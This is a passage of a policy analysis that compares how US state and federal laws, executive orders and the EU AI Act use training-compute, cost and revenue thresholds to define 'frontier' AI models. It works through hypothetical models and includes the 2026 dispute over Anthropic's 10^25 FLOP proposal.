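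The interim test covered a different set of models from the description. It covered protein models, which would normally fail the first condition in the table because they have narrow training data and few uses outside biology. It did not cover a general model trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP, even if that model could plainly help someone make a weapon.

The order does not explain its numbers. Anderljung and colleagues, who used 10^26 as an example, gave the best available reasons for it. It was perhaps more compute than any existing model had needed, so the rule would begin with the next generation. Compute also correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's abilities. They estimated that the compute alone would cost roughly $100 million or more, so any developer above the threshold could afford to comply, while academics and small firms would be exempt. These reasons do not show that models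 become dangerous at 10^26. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a 2024 Associated Press story republished by the Murphy Institute, reports that some lawmakers and safety advocates nevertheless took the number as a signal of danger.

There is even less evidence about why 10^23 was chosen. One plausible reason is that biological models are much smaller than chatbots but work directly with the material from which pathogens are made. Training a protein model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Its developer would have had to report it, while a chatbot with the same size and training data would have been more than 160 times below its own threshold.

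The order also required owners to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster of exactly that size would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. Real training runs use well under full capacity, so a month is more realistic. The government would therefore have known about most clusters able to train a reportable model in a reasonable time.

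A company that crossed the threshold only had to report to the government on its training plans, its protection of the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule. It kept the 10^26 figure and would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Later state laws also used the 10^26 figure.

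### SB 1047 and its two definitions

California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have imposed much heavier duties at the same compute threshold. Under the June version, before training a "covered model", a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

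The state Senate passed a version in May with two alternative tests. A model was covered if its developer trained it using more than 10^26 operations, or if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The performance test was meant to cover efficient models trained with less compute.

It also created a problem for start-ups, because the 2024 standard would never rise. The UK government's Bletchley paper cites research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed each year. If that continued, the compute required to match the 2024 standard after *n* years would be:

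10^26 ÷ 2^n FLOP

By 2029 this would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training at that scale would cost about $3 million at the 2023 price implied by Anderljung and colleagues' estimate, roughly $1 per 10^18 operations. The bill would then have covered companies with fairly modest budgets.

After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost test. In the final text, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. Two invented models from 2026 show the effect, on the assumption that compute by then costs half as much:

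| Model | Order 14110's interim test | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $15 million, equals the 2024 standard | Not covered | Covered, by performance | Not covered: too little compute and too cheap |
| Discount: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $60 million | Covered | Covered, by compute | Not covered: too cheap |

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the cost test changed nothing at first, since 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. The test would have mattered more as prices fell, because the compute threshold was the larger of 10^26 operations and the number of operations $100 million could buy. If the price of 10^26 operations fell to $50 million, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26, and at $10 million it would be 10^27.

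From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would therefore not have brought the efficient model under the law. This was a considerable concession, because the May text had set a level of ability and covered every later model above it, much as Anderljung and colleagues wanted for dangerous models. Under the final text, such models would have fallen outside the law as they became cheap to train, whether or not they had become any safer.

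The final text also covered fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Under the June version, a copy with less fine-tuning was only a "derivative", and the original developer's safety protocol had to account for the risks it posed.

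### Objections and the veto

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, among the bill's opponents. The committee answered the start-ups by pointing to the $100 million floor and noting that the bill neither created a licensing system nor banned models above a certain size. Some open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, feared that the bill would force them to build in a kill switch. The committee replied that developers only had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled.

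These answers address the direct burdens but are less convincing about the indirect ones. A start-up that could never afford to develop a covered model might still build its product on one that a large company had published. That company had to give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives as well as the original, even though it could not recall copies that strangers had modified. It might have decided that keeping the model private was safer, and the start-up, though not itself subject to the law, would have lost access to such models.

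Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing mainly that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that Newsom had criticised it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener also rejected any suggestion that the bill was not based on evidence, saying that leading AI researchers had helped to shape it.

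Newsom was right that the final text covered too few models, as the efficient model shows. But the May version would have covered that model, and legislators had removed the relevant test to satisfy critics who thought the bill too broad. His point about specialised models applies to both versions, but it is a weaker reason for a veto because California could have regulated those models in a separate law. It could have followed Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one.

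## Frontier-model laws and the dispute over compute, 2024 to 2026

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the EU already had a law in force on the most advanced models. Its compute threshold was one-tenth of the bill's, but crossing it only created a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the classification applied unless the developer showed that it should not.

### The EU's systemic-risk category

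The AI Act puts extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is much the same as a foundation model. It enters the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This test is almost the same as the comparison in the British summit paper and has the same drawback, which is that a model can leave the category just because its rivals improve.

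A developer can't easily tell from that phrase whether it has duties, so Article 51 adds a compute threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

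The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Developers in the category must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

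Two weeks earlier the Commission had published guidelines on general-purpose models. Their rough test for whether a model is general-purpose uses a much lower threshold. The model must have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A speech-transcription model above that threshold does not count as general-purpose because it does only one job. The Commission also counts compute used for later training by the same developer and for generating synthetic data, such as text that one model produces to train another.

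The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. The presumption now fits the definition it supports less closely than it once did. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP. A model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP now has little chance of matching them, so its developer has a good argument for leaving the category but still has to persuade the Commission.

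### California, New York and Illinois

American legislators kept the higher compute threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of the new laws by the think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in US bills to Executive Order 14110 and notes that many bills add a cost or revenue test.

Newsom signed California's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. SB 53 drops SB 1047's cost test and instead separates developers by size. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those whose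 annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

A start-up that has raised $2 billion, trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $20 million would therefore have only the lighter duties. That answers much of the SB 1047 critics' concern about young companies. But how closely a model is examined then depends on its developer's revenue, which has no direct connection with what the model can do.

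New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition of "frontier model". A model qualified if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, or if a developer distilled it from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which gives it much of the larger model's ability for less money. The act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

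Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The March 2026 amendments aligned its definitions with California's, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois followed with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A hypothetical case shows the differences. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a large model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then distils it into a smaller one using 5 × 10^25 FLOP of compute costing $25 million.

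| Law | Does it cover the distilled model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Above 10^25 |
| SB 53 | No | Below 10^26 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Yes | Distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | Below 10^26, on California's wording |
| SB 315 | No | Below 10^26 |

The company still has duties in all three states because of its larger model, but it does not have to publish a report on the smaller one, even if more people use it. That could change if the company made the smaller model by cutting parts out of a large one and retraining what remains, as some developers do. This looks like a modification of "a preceding foundation model", in which case SB 53 would add the large model's compute to the total and cover the smaller model.

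New York's original clause also had a gap. It covered the cheaper models of large laboratories but not those of start-ups that imitated them. A start-up that distilled a rival's model for $25 million would have produced a frontier model but would have had no duties, because it had not spent $100 million.

### How good a proxy is compute?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the main case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers know it in advance, and that outsiders can check developers' figures, for example against a cloud provider's records. They consider it the most suitable measure available as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They also call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that evaluations of a model should determine what safeguards it needs, rather than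 compute alone.

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to work. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the far larger Falcon 180B released the year before. The usual formula gives both totals:

Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

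Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The better model used about a fifth of the compute, partly because of algorithmic progress. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in two years.

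Distillation shortens the time it takes for a capability to reach models trained with less compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. Its base model activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek then used 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, to train much smaller models to reason in the same way.

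R1 also illustrates the effect of compute spent after training. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. If it writes 20,000 tokens where an older model of the same size wrote 500, each answer takes about 40 times as much compute, none of which counts as training compute. Tools and better prompting have a similar effect. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that most such techniques improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

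These objections apply more strongly to a compute threshold that legislators fix for years than to the use of compute to sort models from the same year. Among models of similar age, more compute still usually means more capability, which is enough for a first filter. But a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier as spending grows. It also misses more capable models as algorithms improve, because abilities that once required enough compute to cross the threshold come to require less.

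Forecasts suggest that the over-inclusion will grow quickly. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The 10^26 line marked the top of the field when Biden signed his order, but the leading models are now near 10^27.

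A moving threshold would solve that half of the problem. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker also favours thresholds that move with the field, combined with other measures of risk. But a moving threshold makes under-inclusion worse. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and it would rise with each larger run while the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability kept falling.

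### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The law would apply to a company based on its own characteristics, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company's duties would cover all its activities that affect the risk, including how it protects model weights and uses models internally before release.

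Under this approach, nobody has to decide whether a distilled model inherits its teacher's compute, or when a modified model becomes a new one. A company can't avoid the rules by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. The trigger also exempts academics and small firms without anyone having to estimate FLOP.

Under a test based on company spending, a small company with a dangerous model has no duties. How much that matters depends on how long the best-funded companies stay ahead. If dangerous abilities appear first in their laboratories, the test applies to them when they are new, and regulators have some time before cheaper copies arrive, though the test does nothing about the copies. It could also cover a carmaker with a large self-driving programme, unless the law specified which kind of AI spending counted.

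SB 53 combines the two methods by applying its heavier duties only to companies with both a frontier model and high revenue. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it leaves the law with the gaps in both tests.

### The FRONTIER Act and a threshold that can only rise

If compute thresholds soon become outdated, someone needs the power to change them. The US government repeatedly raised its limit on supercomputer exports to countries such as China and Russia, from 2,000 million theoretical operations per second in 1996 to 85,000 million by January 2001. Congress had slowed the process by requiring a 180-day wait after the president reported a planned change. In California, the Department of Technology will advise each year from 2027 on whether to update SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

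Congress is considering a federal version. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definitions largely followed those in the state laws. In July the two representatives introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which has three sponsors from each party. It was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

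The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. The introduced text prints the threshold as 10 multiplied by 26, which would be 260 operations, but Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms that the sponsors mean 10^26. The bill sorts developers into three tiers:

| Tier | Test, beyond having trained or begun training a frontier model | Main added duties |
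|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Reports on new models and on safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework and yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

The bill measures both sums over the previous 36 months. A laboratory that spent $2 billion and earned $60 million in that time would be "large" under the federal bill but not under California law. The spending test covers companies that are building advanced models before they earn much revenue.

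A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The same provision requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are the main reason to lower the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary found in 2028 that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a biological weapon, the bill would give no power to extend the threshold to cover it. The review required every two years only has to determine whether an increase is warranted.

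After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself what the provision allows, and the word "increase" has little ambiguity. The Under Secretary also could not replace compute with a capability test, because the bill delegates power only over the numbers.

The argument for the one-way rule is that a company below the threshold can plan on staying there unless it trains a larger model or Congress lowers the threshold, and that a regulator can't expand its own authority. The rule also has a serious drawback, because other parts of the bill depend on the same definition. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it was a "frontier model", so the emergency power would not cover the small model in the example either. States might be unable to fill the gap, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on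 developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 among the laws it has in mind.

### A classified capability test

In June 2026, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, the White House issued an executive order on AI security that instead uses classified tests of a model's cyber capability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". These tests measure something close to the danger itself, which compute cannot do. A distilled model with strong hacking skills could qualify even if it cost little to train, and a huge model could be excluded if its hacking skills were weak.

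Critics have complained about the secrecy. A developer that can't see the test can't work out in advance whether its next model will qualify, or show that officials have applied the test wrongly. A classified criterion therefore necessarily fails Schuett's test of practicability. Officials have a reason to keep the details private, since a published test could show attackers which skills worry the government most and let developers train their models to fail it. But the government could publish the kinds of ability it tests and the procedure for contesting a result while keeping the questions secret. A cyber test also leaves out models that are dangerous in other areas, such as biology.

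### The dispute over 10^25

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill's scope in a post, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part. He asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued, as EconoTimes reported, that a threshold about a hundred times below the leading models would burden small developers with costs that large laboratories could easily absorb.

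The same number appears in Anthropic's June policy framework, which recommended that federal rules cover developers of models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP (Anthropic, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described the draft bill as a translation of that framework into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

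But Sacks's objection does not address the framework's second condition. A developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At the 2023 price of roughly $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, so many start-ups could cross the compute threshold, and Sacks's criticism would be fair if a bill had no other test. Under the framework's wording, though, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget has no duties, no matter how many such models it trains.

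His point about what will happen "eventually" is stronger. As training gets cheaper, the compute threshold will exclude fewer companies, and the financial test will determine nearly all of which companies are covered. A software company with $600 million in AI revenue could then fall under rules meant for frontier laboratories because it had trained one mid-sized model for its own products. To address this, the framework proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, but that helps only if the agency can also raise the threshold.

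When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it called the 10^26 FLOP threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Anthropic's framework sets a lower threshold, so it would cover a large company's distilled model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not. The framework also states that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

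Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. Cimino has said that Anthropic may reconsider the draft's "risk thresholds", by which he meant the amount of harm that makes a risk catastrophic, a figure the company took from California law. The offer does not cover the 10^25 compute threshold.
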